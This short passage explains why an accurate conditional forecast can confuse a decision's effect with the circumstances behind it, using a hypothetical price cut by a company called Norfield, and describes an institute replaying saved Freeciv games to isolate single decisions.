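Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Companies often cut prices when demand is already weak, so "if Norfield cuts its prices, revenue will probably fall" could be a good forecast even if the cut itself would raise revenue. To separate a decision's effect from the circumstances that prompted it, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on. A newsroom can't replay Norfield's next quarter, so it should limit conditional statements to those that code can calculate.
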